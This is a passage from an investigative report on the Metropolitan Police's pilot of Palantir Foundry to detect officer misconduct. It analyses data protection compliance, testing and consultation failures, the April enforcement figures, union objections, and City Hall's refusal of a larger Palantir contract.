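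None of these entries proves a breach of the law on 3 November. Under Article 35 the assessment must cover the measures "envisaged" to address the risks, so a controller may list safeguards it has not yet built. The duty to keep personal data secure became urgent on 18 December, when live data arrived. If the entries describe the position in early November, the Met had six weeks to complete the controls. If they were still accurate at the end of March, it had held health data on its workforce for more than three months without access logging. Computer Weekly asked about the unfinished controls, and the force declined to answer. Jukes later wrote that the pilot showed the Met could "move at pace while maintaining appropriate controls", but did not say when the force had completed these.

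### Testing on the live system

Developers normally test new software on a pre-production system, a separate copy that works like the real one, which they can fill with invented or disguised records. If a mistake in the settings let every sergeant read the whole force's sickness records, a tester could notice it there without exposing anyone's real records. If the mistake were made on the live system, sergeants might already have read their colleagues' records by the time it was found, and correcting the setting would not undo that.

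The Met skipped this stage. In comments dated 3 November, the senior responsible officer acknowledged that "full testing has not been completed in the usual manner" and accepted testing "in situ" as a partial mitigation. The reason given was the need to balance "maintaining the speed of the pilot and ensuring appropriate safeguards". The officer was "satisfied with the testing to date".

Every system needs some testing with real data eventually, because real records contain misspelt names, missing dates and duplicate entries that developers may not think to invent. A pilot with a handful of users also exposes fewer people to a mistake than a full launch would. But a small group of users is a safeguard only if the system keeps everyone else out, and the Met had only partly implemented its automated access controls. The officer's cautious wording, "I understand this risk has been partially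 mitigated", also suggests that the officer was relying on what others had reported.

The Met had planned more carefully for its in-house Enterprise Data Platform. A MOPAC decision paper on that project records that the force built a "proof of concept" area to check the technical design before starting on the live version. It also planned a DPIA for each new data set. For the Palantir pilot, which had 90 sources, the published record shows one assessment that the Met updated as it went along.

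The Met had also recently had problems from mixing test and live systems. In 2020 a coding fault let a small set of test data into the live Police National Database, which forces use to share intelligence. When the ICO (2023) announced its reprimand of the Met, it said the fault had caused the database to reject some files on organised crime groups, and that the force had not noticed for a considerable time. In its *Reprimand*, the ICO criticised the Met for having no automated check that its files had loaded correctly, although the database had been running since 2011. The force then took more than six months to warn its partner organisations.

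In 2020 test data got into a live system, while in 2025 the Met put real data into a system it had not fully tested. The earlier fault lost no records, and the ICO saw no evidence of actual damage, but it thought that proper separation and review of code would probably have limited the problem. It recommended that the Met document how it tests, reviews and deploys code, particularly in software that handles potentially sensitive data. Two and a half years later, a senior official at the Met accepted less testing than usual for software that would handle health and misconduct records.

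Because the risk was only partly mitigated, the Met may also have needed to consult the ICO before processing the data, which is compulsory if the remaining risk is high. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* confirms that this applies to law enforcement work too. Computer Weekly does not quote a final risk rating or mention any consultation with the regulator. The Met may have judged that the remaining risk was no longer high. If it had consulted the ICO on 3 November, the regulator's initial eight weeks to respond would have run until 29 December, 11 days after live data began to flow.

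### The decision not to consult staff

The Met recorded consultation with the people whose data it would process as "Considered and not required", without giving a reason. "Required" does not quite match the law, since the test under Article 35 is whether consultation is appropriate.

That wording gives a police force discretion, so a decision not to consult is not automatically unlawful. The ICO's guidance does not have the force of legislation, but lawyers who advise employers take it seriously. Two law firms, BCLP and Wiggin, tell employers to record a decision not to consult.

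The Met's best argument would have been that consultation could warn corrupt officers. The former head of the Special Constabulary, for example, might have used such a warning. In July and August 2025 this officer used a work phone to photograph intimate images, set to disappear after one viewing, that a woman had sent to the officer's personal phone. The officer then sent the copies to the personal phone and deleted them from the work phone, Hits Radio reported. Someone that careful would probably take more care after reading a consultation paper that mentioned checks on work phones.

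The argument is weaker for most of the pilot's other data. An officer who learns about the project in November cannot easily alter October's building-entry logs or withdraw a complaint that someone else made in 2023. A warning would mainly change what officers did next, which would be a benefit for a project that the Met described as prevention. Rowley had already announced publicly in October that the force was testing AI on its data.

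The Met could have held confidential meetings with the Federation and the staff unions to discuss which records it would use, who could see them and how an officer could challenge a mistake, without revealing the warning signs and thresholds. This would also have answered the objection that consulting 50,000 people during a pilot of eight to twelve weeks was impractical. The Met had enough time to hold a few such meetings in the more than six weeks between completing the assessment and loading live data.

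The Met could not easily have justified secrecy by treating the whole exercise as covert monitoring. Wiggin explains that employers may monitor workers without their knowledge only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. That exception might cover officers whom investigators already suspect, but it is much harder to apply to an entire workforce, most of whom, in the Met's own words, serve "with dedication and integrity".

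The Met gave the same answer on consultation for the whole project, but its legal position depends on which part is involved. For criminal investigations under Part 3 of the 2018 Act, the law does not expressly require consultation, and the risk of warning suspects is a strong reason to avoid it. For sickness, attendance and team culture, the UK GDPR most likely applies, and it is difficult to see why confidential talks with staff representatives would have been inappropriate.

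Consulting officers might also have improved the system, because they know things about the data that an analyst may not. A custody sergeant could explain why one team always has high overtime, and an officer with a chronic illness could describe what their absences look like on a roster. The Met could have used that knowledge before it decided which patterns should count as warning signs. Officers later told The Nerve, a news site, that they feared for their privacy and were concerned that nobody had consulted them.

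## Repeated extensions and the data protection officer's advice, December 2025 to March 2026

Live data about the Met's workforce began flowing into Foundry on 18 December 2025. Under the original contract, the pilot was due to end on 13 January 2026, and the data was due for deletion then. Instead, the Met extended the pilot to the end of April while it waited for software that its staff could test. Computer Weekly gives the following dates.

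| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Live data starts to flow into Foundry |
| 8 January 2026 | The Met extends the pilot to 31 March |
| 9 January | The Met notes in the DPIA that Palantir is still loading data, and expects user testing to start after 30 January |
| 13 January | Original end of the contract, with data due for deletion |
| 22 January | The Met now expects a first version on 1 April |
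| 4 March | The Met extends the pilot to the end of April |
| 12 March | The Met notes that there is still no version to test |
| 31 March | The Met extends the contract to 30 April, and the DPO submits advice |

The Met was waiting for a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version of a system that users can try. On 9 January it wrote that "Palantir are not in a position to actually start a pilot". On 22 January it postponed the MVP to 1 April, the day after the extended pilot was due to end. The Met would then have had to extend the pilot again or end it without trying the product.

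When the Met first extended the pilot, Foundry had held live data for three weeks and had no version that users could test. The Met noted on 12 March that there was still no such version. Four days later, two of its senior officials briefed the Deputy Mayor on what Jukes calls "the CSIE pilot that we had delivered". Jukes described the extension more favourably in June, writing that the Met had seen the pilot's potential in the first three months and used the next three to "evaluate performance, usability, and operational benefit".

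Both accounts may be accurate. Specialists can search joined data before the dashboards are ready for ordinary users, and Jukes was writing with hindsight. But if specialists were producing findings in March, the Met was looking for misconduct with a system that its intended users had not yet tested.

### Months of data without a product

Under data protection law, storing records counts as processing them, even if nobody looks at them. An officer's sickness history could be stolen or misused from the day it reached Foundry, and the Met had recorded important safeguards as unfinished. The pilot's benefits, however, depended on investigators having a system they could use.

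The Met had a good practical reason to load the sources needed for a first version early, since developers need real records to match rosters with building-access logs reliably. This was a weaker reason to keep adding sources while that version was delayed by months.

The force could have worked in stages, starting with rosters, entry logs and second-job declarations from one part of London, then checking whether the low-attendance pattern found anything before deciding what to load next. Palantir says it usually works in a similar way, dividing work into "sprints" of one or two weeks so that customers can comment and change priorities. Computer Weekly does not report how many of the 90 planned sources the Met had loaded by March.

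Each extension also postponed the deletion of health and misconduct records. The UK GDPR requires a controller to keep identifiable data no longer than necessary for its purpose. The notes that Computer Weekly quotes from January to March are about progress on the software. They include no reassessment of the risk of holding the data or of whether the Met still needed all of it.

### When the DPO gave advice

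The DPO's advice is dated 31 March 2026, 103 days after live loading began and almost five months after the senior responsible officer declared the testing satisfactory. No earlier advice from the DPO is publicly known, though the DPO may have commented earlier in emails or meetings. The law requires a controller to seek the DPO's advice while it carries out the assessment, so the Met asked too late if it first did so in 2026.

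The DPO's March advice refers to data "to be shared with Palantir" and to people whose data "will be processed", although the Met had been sharing and processing live data since December. The DPO may have drafted the text before the data went live, in which case the Met may have gone ahead knowing of these concerns. Or the DPO may not have known in March that the system already held live data. The wording could also just be loose drafting.

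In the passages Computer Weekly quotes, the DPO raised serious concerns but did not tell the Met to stop. On the same day, the Met's executive committee agreed in principle to the investment case for Unified Operational Analytics, a much larger system that would have included the pilot's functions. Jukes does not say whether the committee had seen the DPO's advice.

### A changed purpose

The DPO wrote that the Met had originally collected the data in each system for a purpose "different to the envisaged purpose of this pilot". Elsewhere in the DPIA, when asked whether it was using personal data strictly for the purposes for which it had collected it, the Met answered, "No, the data is used for additional purposes not originally specified."

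That answer does not by itself show a breach, because the law allows data to be used for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Some of the pilot's sources are easier to defend than others. Officers who claim overtime can expect their employer to check the claims. The force already keeps complaints in Centurion to deal with misconduct, so the DPO may have overstated the change of purpose for that system. Sickness records are harder to defend because officers supply them to get sick pay and support, and may not expect the force to search them for reasons to investigate.

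Section 36 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also restricts how the Met can use custody and stop and search records. A force that collected data for law enforcement may use it for another purpose only if the law authorises that use. Searching custody records for crimes by officers is still law enforcement, but using them to study a team's culture may not be, in which case the Met would need to identify the law that allows it. Computer Weekly does not report such an analysis for any of the data sources.

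The Met said publicly that the pilot brought together "data it already lawfully holds". This reasonably answers any concern that the force had bought information about its officers or started collecting new kinds. But the law applies to each use of data separately, so holding the data lawfully doesn't settle whether the Met could lawfully use it in the pilot.

An employer can lawfully keep a record that someone was off work for six weeks with depression, so that it can arrange sick pay and a gradual return to work. A manager who looked up that record when choosing whom to promote would very likely break the law, even though the employer still holds it lawfully. Looking for misconduct is a much better reason to use a record than deciding a promotion, but the Met still has to justify it.

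Joining records can also produce information that no single system contains. A roster shows who worked with each sergeant, and a sickness record shows who was absent. Together they might show that several officers are regularly off sick after working with the same sergeant. That could help the force find a bully, but it could also lead a manager to suspect the officers of avoiding work.

### More data than the pilot strictly needed

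The DPO's second concern was the "considerable amount of data" going to Palantir. The DPO thought this conflicted with data minimisation, and asked whether the data was adequate, relevant and necessary for the pilot. The Met had written in the DPIA that "we are sharing additional data with the supplier" to support "more holistic views/insights" and "more proactive investigations".

Sometimes more data makes a system fairer. If Foundry had attendance records but no record of approved leave, it might flag officers who were on holiday. The requirement that data be adequate is therefore a good reason to include leave records. The wish for a "holistic" view doesn't help decide what to include, because almost any record adds something to the picture of a person.

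The Met seems to have understood this when it applied the Bank Mellat test. It wrote that analysing "certain relevant data" might be rationally connected to preventing misconduct, but that "transferring all data we hold is not rationally connected" unless the force could show why it needed each category. This is stricter than the test's usual second question, because courts normally consider less intrusive measures under the third.

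The Met's own standard required a reason for every category of data. The data protection officer was still concerned after seeing a spreadsheet listing the systems. Computer Weekly asked the force to justify sharing data that was "not essential", and the force declined to answer.

### Applying the test to sickness records

Preventing corruption and sexual abuse by police officers is clearly an important enough aim to satisfy the first part of the Bank Mellat test.

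The second question is whether sickness records have a rational connection to that aim. The answer depends on the kind of misconduct. An officer who works a second job while claiming to be ill is defrauding the force, and absence records are obvious evidence. Their connection with racist remarks or sexual misconduct is much weaker. For those, the Met would have to rely on the general correlation it has described between sickness and poor standards, but it has published no figures for this.

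The third question is whether the Met could have processed less data. To find sick-leave fraud, it needs the dates of absences but usually not the medical reasons, and it could start with officers who have declared second jobs. Computer Weekly does not report whether the force loaded medical reasons or only dates. The Met could object that a narrow search would miss undeclared jobs and patterns nobody had thought to look for.

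The Met could have tested that objection on closed cases. It had dismissed hundreds of people in recent years, so it could have compared their past absences with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If the absences revealed nothing that rosters and complaints did not, the Met would have had little reason to load everyone else's absence records. A useful result would have given it the evidence it lacked, while intruding on the privacy of far fewer people.

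The fourth question is whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion. The benefit is the number of extra cases that investigators find by using sickness records. The force has to weigh this against the effect on tens of thousands of people whose absences become searchable, especially those with disabilities or recurring illnesses. The intrusion had begun in December, but by mid-March the Met had no product to test and so had little means of measuring the benefit.

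A search limited to absence dates and declared second jobs would probably pass the test, but loading the whole workforce's sickness records in case a pattern emerges is much harder to justify, at least on the reasoning that has become public.

### Telling staff, training users and checking logs

The DPO recommended "transparent communication" with the people whose data the Met would process, and said the force should send officers and staff a document explaining the project's purpose and scope, along with answers to their likely questions. The DPO added that because the purpose had changed, the Met was required to tell them about the change and its lawful basis.

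In the published passages, the DPO asked the Met only to inform staff, which it could do after making every decision. Consulting them would have meant asking for their views while it could still change the plan. Computer Weekly nonetheless presents the advice as the opposite of the Met's decision not to consult.

The Met had to inform people before it reused their data, so by 31 March the advice was too late for the data already in Foundry. The law allows a controller to withhold this information where giving it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. That exemption could cover the details of an investigation or the thresholds that trigger a flag, but it would be hard to use it to justify withholding a general notice that the Met was comparing rosters, absences and building access, particularly since such a notice might deter misconduct.

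The DPO also asked for a clear data-handling policy, training for staff who used Foundry, and auditing that would make their actions fully traceable.

Palantir's software could support the auditing. Palantir says in its government catalogue entry that customers can see audit information on their own users' and the supplier's activity in real time, and can choose how long to keep it. The Met would still have had to set up routine checks of the logs, deciding who reviewed them and what counted as suspicious.

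This part of the advice was less overdue than the rest, because the force could still train ordinary users before they received a working product. But anyone already handling live records had needed clear rules and auditing since December.

### What Palantir could do with the data

The DPO also asked whether Palantir would delete the data after the trial or keep a copy, and how it would use any copy it kept. The DPO wrote that it was "not currently clear what will happen to the data". If Palantir planned to train its models on the data, the DPO assumed that the company would be acting as "an independent controller".

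A controller decides why data is used. When Palantir links an officer's shifts and absences so that the Met can look for misconduct, the Met has chosen the purpose, so it is the controller. Palantir, as the processor, can still make some technical decisions. *PPN 020*, the government's guidance for public buyers, allows a processor to decide some of the ways it handles data, as far as its contract permits.

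If Palantir used the same records to improve a product for other customers, it would be acting for its own purpose and would be the controller for that use. It would need its own lawful basis and a further legal condition for using health data, and it would have to tell officers what it was doing. The Met would have to justify giving its employees' sickness records to a company for the company's benefit, when this would do little to root out misconduct.

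Palantir says publicly that it does not do this. In its privacy statement, it says that it acts as a processor for its customers and follows their instructions. Palantir's (2026) standard terms for government buyers allow it to process a customer's data "solely to provide the Service". Under these terms, the customer owns its data and any analysis produced from it, which would include the pilot's flags. The terms also allow Palantir to improve its product using statistics on how customers use the software, but these statistics must not include personal data or the customer's own data.

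However, Palantir's public descriptions of its access to customer data can be too reassuring. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, said that the company had no more access to NHS data than Microsoft has to what people write in Word, according to City AM's *Palantir boss rebuts Polanski's wild NHS claims*. Palantir's catalogue entry says that its employees may have access to a customer's data if the company has authorised them and assigned them to that customer's project. Mosley was talking about the NHS, where the arrangements may differ. The Met needed to know which Palantir employees could open its records during the pilot.

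The Met's order form, which might contain special terms, does not appear to be public. But the force bought the pilot through G-Cloud 14, and the framework's standard terms appear in another buyer's contract on Contracts Finder, a government database. Under those terms, the supplier may use the buyer's data only as necessary to provide the service, unless the buyer consents in writing to another use. Unless the Met agreed to something different, Palantir could not train its own models on the data.

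It is therefore strange that the DPO still had to ask. The people running the pilot may not have shown the DPO the contract, the order form may have been unclear, or the DPO may have wanted Palantir's answer in writing. Whatever the reason, the Met should have settled the question before it sent Palantir any live data.

The standard terms also require the supplier to stop using the data when the contract ends, and to destroy all copies when the buyer tells it to in writing, or after 12 months. If the pilot had ended on 30 April 2026 and the Met had sent no instruction, Palantir could have held the records until the end of April 2027. In its catalogue entry, Palantir promises to delete its copies at no extra charge, but it gives no deadline.

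Palantir's 2026 terms, published for a later framework than the pilot's, can give a customer 30 days to retrieve its data before the company deletes it or makes it inaccessible. Palantir keeps some security records, including usernames and search queries, for two years. If similar terms applied to the pilot, a log might still show that an investigator had searched for a particular officer long after that officer's records were gone.

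Palantir's 2026 terms also require the customer to promise that it has given people every notice the law requires, which leaves the force responsible for notifying officers. The Metropolitan Police's privacy notice names the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, as controller, which makes him legally responsible for what the Met tells them.

The Met has not publicly answered the DPO's questions about the end of the trial. In June, MOPAC allowed the pilot to continue for another 12 months, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). This extension probably postponed deletion again.

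## The pilot becomes public, February to May 2026

The Met had been running the pilot for four months before it publicly named Palantir as its supplier. It had earlier declined to confirm that it used the company's technology. HR Grapevine's *'Automated suspicion'* (2026) reports that in February, after a Guardian story, the force acknowledged a "time-limited pilot" that joined data from several internal systems. By then Foundry had held live data on the workforce for about two months.

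The government's procurement site published the contract notice on 23 February, the same day Police Professional carried the Met's confirmation. *New fears over spread of Palantir's influence*, an article for The Nerve (Colbert and Osborne-Crowley, 2026), reports that the notice dated the contract from 1 February to 30 April 2026. The DPIA, which was not yet public, puts the pilot's start at 14 October 2025, more than three months before the date in the notice.

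### The reasoning about sickness and overtime

In February the Met justified the pilot by citing a correlation between poor standards and high levels of sickness, absence or overtime. In April it made the looser claim that "these trends can indicate deeper issues affecting wellbeing, behaviour or integrity". Almost any long absence may be related to an officer's wellbeing, so the April claim is easier to defend, but it is a weaker reason to show the record to professional standards. The force named no study for either claim.

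Even a real correlation could mislead investigators. Officers who learn that they are under investigation may go off sick with stress, and an absence that follows the allegation could not have helped anyone detect the misconduct. Officers who work overtime may also attract more complaints without behaving any worse, because someone who works 60 hours a week probably meets more members of the public than someone who works 40. To deal with both problems, the Met would have to count only absences from before the first allegation, and compare complaints per hour worked instead of per officer.

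The Police Federation, the national staff association, raised a similar concern in February. It said "opaque or untested tools" might mistake heavy workloads, sickness or overtime for signs of wrongdoing, and called the approach "automated suspicion".

Police Professional also listed opening files unrelated to an officer's assigned cases, an input much closer to misconduct itself. An officer who looks up a former partner on a police database has probably broken the rules already, so investigators do not need a general correlation to justify asking why. Police Professional described the new system as continuous vetting, in contrast to the usual check at a single point in time.

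### The April week of action

In late April the Met announced figures for what its Professionalism Directorate had done "over the past week" using the pilot and other technology.

| Alleged conduct | Arrests, investigations and assessments | Prevention notices |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | 2 officers arrested; 2 others suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct | None reported |
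| Abuse of the duty rostering system for personal or financial gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct | About 500 |
| Breach of the hybrid working policy | 42 senior leaders under assessment for misconduct | None reported |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct | 30 |

Gross misconduct is a breach serious enough to justify dismissal. The senior leaders ranged from chief inspectors to chief superintendents, and some had spent less than 40 per cent of their working time in a Met building. The Freemasons are a fraternal society with private meetings, and the Met requires officers to declare membership.

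Other reports give three arrests and add rape to the list of alleged offences. They include Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026) and The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir AI* (2026). The Met had said it expected more arrests, so the third probably came soon after it released the first figures.

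The week was the time the Met spent acting on its findings, after months of loading and analysing data. Jukes later called the operation the Met's "first week of action" based on information from the pilot, and Computer Weekly's timeline shows live data flowing from 18 December, about 18 weeks before the announcement. Some coverage treated the week as the length of time the software had been running. Computer Weekly itself, summarising the BBC's April report, wrote that the results came "within a week of Palantir's roll-out". If the first working version arrived on 1 April as planned, ordinary users had had it for a little over three weeks by the announcement.

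### What the figures can prove

If nobody appears in the table twice, the Met took some action against about 686 people, and 530 of them (77 per cent) received only a prevention notice. The announcement does not explain what a prevention notice involves, but the Met gave 30 notices for "suspected but uncorroborated" membership of the Freemasons, so an officer can receive one without proof. The 500 notices about rosters therefore cannot be counted as 500 confirmed abuses.

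The radio station LBC went much further. Feldman's article *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* said that "hundreds of rogue police officers are now facing the sack". The Met's figures do not support this. It was assessing the 42 senior leaders for misconduct, which normally leads to a warning if proven. Excluding them and the people who received notices leaves 114 officers, including all 98 in the roster group, some of whom may have faced only the lesser charge of misconduct. An assessment is also an early step, in which the force decides how serious an allegation would be if true.

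One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that a notice had been a mistake. The officer had booked annual leave for a birthday, then cancelled it to sit a work-related exam, and the Met included that change in its warning about roster abuse. The officer said a basic inquiry would have cleared this up. The account is anonymous, lacks the Met's side, and doesn't establish how common such mistakes were. Such a mistake is plausible, though, since a roster records that someone changed a day but may not record why.

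It is unclear how closely anyone checked the notices, because the Met has not said how long reviewers spent on each case or whether they spoke to officers first. At two hours each, the roughly 600 roster cases would take 1,200 hours, a full week's work for 30 people. The Met may have done much of this checking before the week of action.

In June, Jukes reported 7,000 anomalies but did not say how many people they involved or how many were typing mistakes. If they came from the rostering system, a single officer could account for dozens. The total gives an idea of how much there was to check, but does not measure wrongdoing.

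To judge the software, the Met would need to know how many people it flagged and what investigators then found. Extending the earlier invented example of 500 serious wrongdoers in a workforce of 50,000 shows why both matter. Suppose investigators look into every flag, correctly clear 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the guilty.

| Stage (invented figures) | Guilty | Innocent | Share who are guilty |
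|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | 500 | 49,500 | 1% |
| Flagged by the system | 400 | 2,475 | 14% |
| Still under suspicion after review | 360 | about 248 | 59% |

The system flags 2,875 people in this example. A flagged person is 14 times as likely to be guilty as someone picked at random, so the flags would help investigators decide where to look. But most flags are wrong, so a flag is a poor reason to send anyone a warning. Even after a fairly careful review, about 248 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and 140 wrongdoers would have escaped.

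The Met has published no error rate, so its real results could be much better or worse than these.

### Which cases needed Palantir?

The Met credited the April results to "these capabilities and technologies", without separating Foundry's contribution from that of other tools. Some of the cases don't obviously require AI or data from 90 sources. An analyst could find senior leaders who were rarely in the office by comparing their working hours with building-entry records. A check on the rostering system alone might reveal officers who repeatedly changed their shifts at the last minute to earn more. Foundry may have made such checks faster, especially if the records were hard to extract from the Met's older systems.

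None of the published categories is about sickness either. The Met had put sickness first when it explained the pilot in February, and had singled out health data in the DPIA as a reason for the high-risk rating. Absence records may have contributed to cases in the published categories, such as fraud. But the published figures include no separate result that would justify using health data, the most sensitive data in the pilot.

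The Freemasonry cases seem to have come at least partly from a source other than rosters. Jukes wrote that some officers had used Met devices for activity connected with an association they should have declared, which a roster would not show.

The Met has also not published a comparison with its ordinary methods, which were already removing many people. In the April announcement it attributed more than 1,500 exits over three years, or about 500 a year, to stronger vetting and professional standards. The same announcement reported the first dismissal under new national vetting regulations, of an officer with four written warnings dating back to 2015, including for sexual misconduct involving junior colleagues. The Met could identify that officer without new software, but a legal challenge had stopped it from using its earlier dismissal process. The new regulations provided another route to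 dismissal.

In a fair comparison, two teams of investigators would examine similar groups of officers, one using Foundry and the other using the existing systems. The Met could then count each team's proven cases, false leads and hours worked. It could also test Foundry on old cases to see whether it would have flagged the officers before a colleague or a member of the public complained.

In October 2026 the Met dismissed James Deller, the Special Constabulary head who had copied intimate images, after an accelerated hearing. It will add him to the list of people barred from policing. Hits Radio reports that the misconduct came to light during a week-long operation against misconduct and corruption, which appears to be the April one. The case is good evidence that the operation uncovered at least one serious case, but weaker evidence that Foundry did, because investigators also used Lawful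 Business Monitoring.

### Lawful Business Monitoring

Lawful Business Monitoring is the Met's term for checking how its staff use the force's phones, computers and systems. The name probably comes from the UK rules that allow organisations to monitor communications on their own networks for limited purposes, such as detecting crime or unauthorised use. The rules require them to make reasonable efforts to tell users that monitoring may take place.

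The monitoring can show that someone sent a photograph from a work phone at a certain time, while Foundry can show whether the sender was on duty and who else had entered the building. The work-phone case that Jukes described relied on both kinds of evidence.

It is unclear how much information passes between the two. Some probably does, because the Met lists "repeated system misuse" among the warning signs the pilot identifies, and Foundry could not detect this without records of how people use police systems.

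One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met was discussing installing Palantir software on civilian staff's devices. Foundry normally receives records from other systems and does not need to run on each employee's phone, so any new software on the devices was more likely part of the monitoring upgrade, though data from it could still end up in Foundry.

### The Federation's objections

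The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, responded to the April announcement by advising its members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying Met devices when off duty. Its general secretary, Matt Cane, called the use of AI "an outrageous and unforgivable invasion of privacy" and said it was neither proportionate nor just.

Cane said the Federation had known for several weeks that the Met intended to upgrade its Lawful Business Monitoring software, but that nobody had told it the upgrade would include Palantir's AI. By April the Met had publicly confirmed that it was working with Palantir on professional standards, so the complaint makes more sense as an objection to how the force treated its staff association. The Met had decided not to consult the workforce, and when it discussed monitoring with the Federation, it apparently left out the most controversial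 part.

Cane's most serious claim concerned "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking" that could follow officers on rest days and at home. The Metropolitan Police Federation also warned that the Met could misuse location data to question overtime, sickness or performance without context. A phone left in a car outside a hospital might belong to an officer visiting a parent, receiving treatment or guarding a prisoner.

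The Met's account of the April results does not mention tracking phones, and building-entry records would be enough to measure office attendance. So it is unclear whether the force was collecting location data around the clock, or whether any of it reached Foundry. Officers could not easily find out. One told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that "we don't know what information they're using", and was angry that the force might have been tracking work phones and laptops all along.

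If the Met does track devices continuously, it would have to justify this under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act makes part of UK law. Article 8 protects private life, but a public authority can interfere with it if the interference is lawful and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The Met could argue that some misconduct happens off duty, such as working a second job during sick leave or sexually exploiting vulnerable people. That is a strong argument for tracking a particular suspect, but a much weaker one for recording where 30,000 officers spend their days off, particularly as the force knows from its rosters when each officer is on duty and could limit routine tracking to those hours.

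The Federation said it was considering legal action under Article 8 and taking urgent advice. It is unclear whether it later brought a claim.

Its advice about devices was hard for some officers to follow. One told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that officers must use their work phones and laptops and can face discipline for not logging in enough. The officer planned to keep any new laptop in the garage in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals. Another said that officers who had hoped for reassurance from a message on the Met's intranet found it "quite aggressive". In *AI*, a further statement in May, the Metropolitan Police Federation blamed the secret monitoring of officers' movements for "a lot of sleepless nights and anxiety".

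Civilian staff knew even less. The Public and Commercial Services union, which represents some of them, confirmed that the Met had informally told it of plans to start monitoring its members. The Met had not named the software or formally consulted the union. Members' personnel records were probably already in Foundry, since the DPIA covered staff as well as officers.

### The Met's reply and the case for supervision

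Jukes answered some of these concerns before the London Assembly's police committee in May. He said officers were not under any "additional surveillance in the workplace". He also said that the force had considered how such "divisive" technology might damage its reputation, and that the technology had identified "unacceptable, dishonest, corrosive behaviours".

His denial is reasonable if surveillance means collecting new information, because the Met says the pilot uses records it already had. But it does not address the Federation's main fear, which was about officers' time away from work. It is also somewhat at odds with his letter a month later, in which he praised the pilot as an "always on 'discovery' tool" that could identify wrongdoing "24/7". Officers could fairly call it additional surveillance if a computer now searches their old records day and night.

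The Met also argued in April that the public supported its approach, citing support of around 80 per cent for live facial recognition and 85 per cent for police drones, but neither figure is about searching employees' sickness records. Jaffer reports that when the Police Foundation, a research charity, asked Londoners about police use of AI in general, 40 per cent opposed it and 33 per cent supported it.

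The national Police Federation argued in February that forces should concentrate on "proper supervision, fair processes and human judgment". The Charing Cross scandal supports its case. Unlike software that compares rosters with complaints, a sergeant who spends time with a team can hear a racist joke, notice that a new recruit is afraid to object, and challenge the behaviour on the spot. A good supervisor may also know that an officer's overtime has risen because two colleagues have left, so professional standards would not need to investigate it.

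Supervision had failed at Charing Cross, where the Met moved 16 sergeants out of the custody suite after the BBC's investigation. Supervisors can join in misconduct, ignore it or be absent when it happens. In the April figures on office attendance, the 42 people under assessment were senior leaders, some of whom were rarely in a Met building. Checking attendance records can expose that problem when junior officers are reluctant to report their bosses. A manager then has to find out whether the absences had a good reason and make sure someone is supervising the team.

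The pilot had been due to end on 30 April, but the Met extended it again to 15 May. On that day, it would not tell Colbert and Osborne-Crowley whether the work would continue. It also refused to say whether it had paid Palantir for the extra time, calling the matter "commercially sensitive".

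## City Hall blocks a larger contract and Palantir sues, April to October 2026

After the pilot, the Met planned to buy Unified Operational Analytics (UOA), a Palantir contract worth about a hundred times as much. The first year would have cost £25.3 million and an optional second year £24.8 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir*. The pilot would have become part of UOA and was also the Met's main argument for buying the rest. Jukes wrote that the pilot had greatly increased the force's confidence in joining up its data and shown that the work could go faster than the Met had thought possible.

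The Met drew that conclusion early. On 31 March, the day before the pilot's first testable version was due, the Met's executive committee endorsed the plan for buying UOA. On 10 April it conditionally approved a contract with the only supplier it had identified. The week of action, the pilot's best-known result, came later that month.

### From staff records to criminal intelligence

UOA would have extended the software from the Met's workforce to the people it investigates. In one of Jukes's examples, ten people spend about eight hours searching 50 intelligence reports for about 50 named individuals. One person using UOA would need an hour, because an automated search would already have rated the intelligence red, amber or green by risk. Analysing a seized mobile phone would take two hours instead of 48, which would reduce backlogs in cases such as violence against women and girls. The force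 also wanted to identify "high harm individuals and locations" and find risks that nobody had thought to look for.

If those estimates are right, victims would wait less time for investigators to examine the evidence. But seized phones also hold messages from friends and relatives unconnected to the case, so UOA would have processed data about many people whom the police do not suspect of anything. A false flag in the pilot might bring an innocent officer a warning, whereas a report that UOA wrongly rated green might leave someone in danger because no detective read it in time.

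The pilot could not show how well the software would do this work. It matched rosters with building-entry records, which is some evidence that Foundry can connect the Met's systems, but it did not test whether the software can rank intelligence reports correctly. Other forces' experience is more relevant. Jukes wrote that those forces had shown a possible saving of about 1,000 hours per advanced operation, but did not explain how they had measured it.

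### Seven weeks of meetings

The contract was worth far more than £500,000, the threshold at which the Met needs MOPAC's approval. On 31 March the executive committee decided to seek that approval while it went ahead with the purchase. According to Jukes's timeline, MOPAC's representative was present and did not object. The Met sent MOPAC its business case on 2 April, and by 10 April it had chosen a supplier, on condition that the price was between £15 million and £25 million a year. At that day's meeting, the MOPAC representative raised concerns about the pace. MOPAC then took UOA off the agenda for its own investment meeting on 13 April.

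Over the next month, MOPAC's officials discussed Palantir with NHS England, Bedfordshire Police and a member of the London Policing Ethics Panel, and met the company. The Met sent MOPAC a 21-page note covering its choice of supplier, data security and public trust. On 28 April, at MOPAC's request, it also sent the redacted DPIA for the pilot and an equality impact assessment. MOPAC sent 49 further questions the next day, and the Met answered them a week later in 16 pages.

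Jukes expected the proposal to go before a board chaired at City Hall on 26 May. Instead, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing and crime, phoned him on 21 May to say that a letter refusing the contract was on its way.

### The missing procurement strategy

In the letter, Comer-Schwartz told Rowley that the Met had not presented its procurement strategy to MOPAC for approval, although MOPAC had "specifically emphasised" the requirement. She called this a "clear and serious breach" of procedure and said she had received no acceptable explanation for it (Alliance News, *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir*, 2026).

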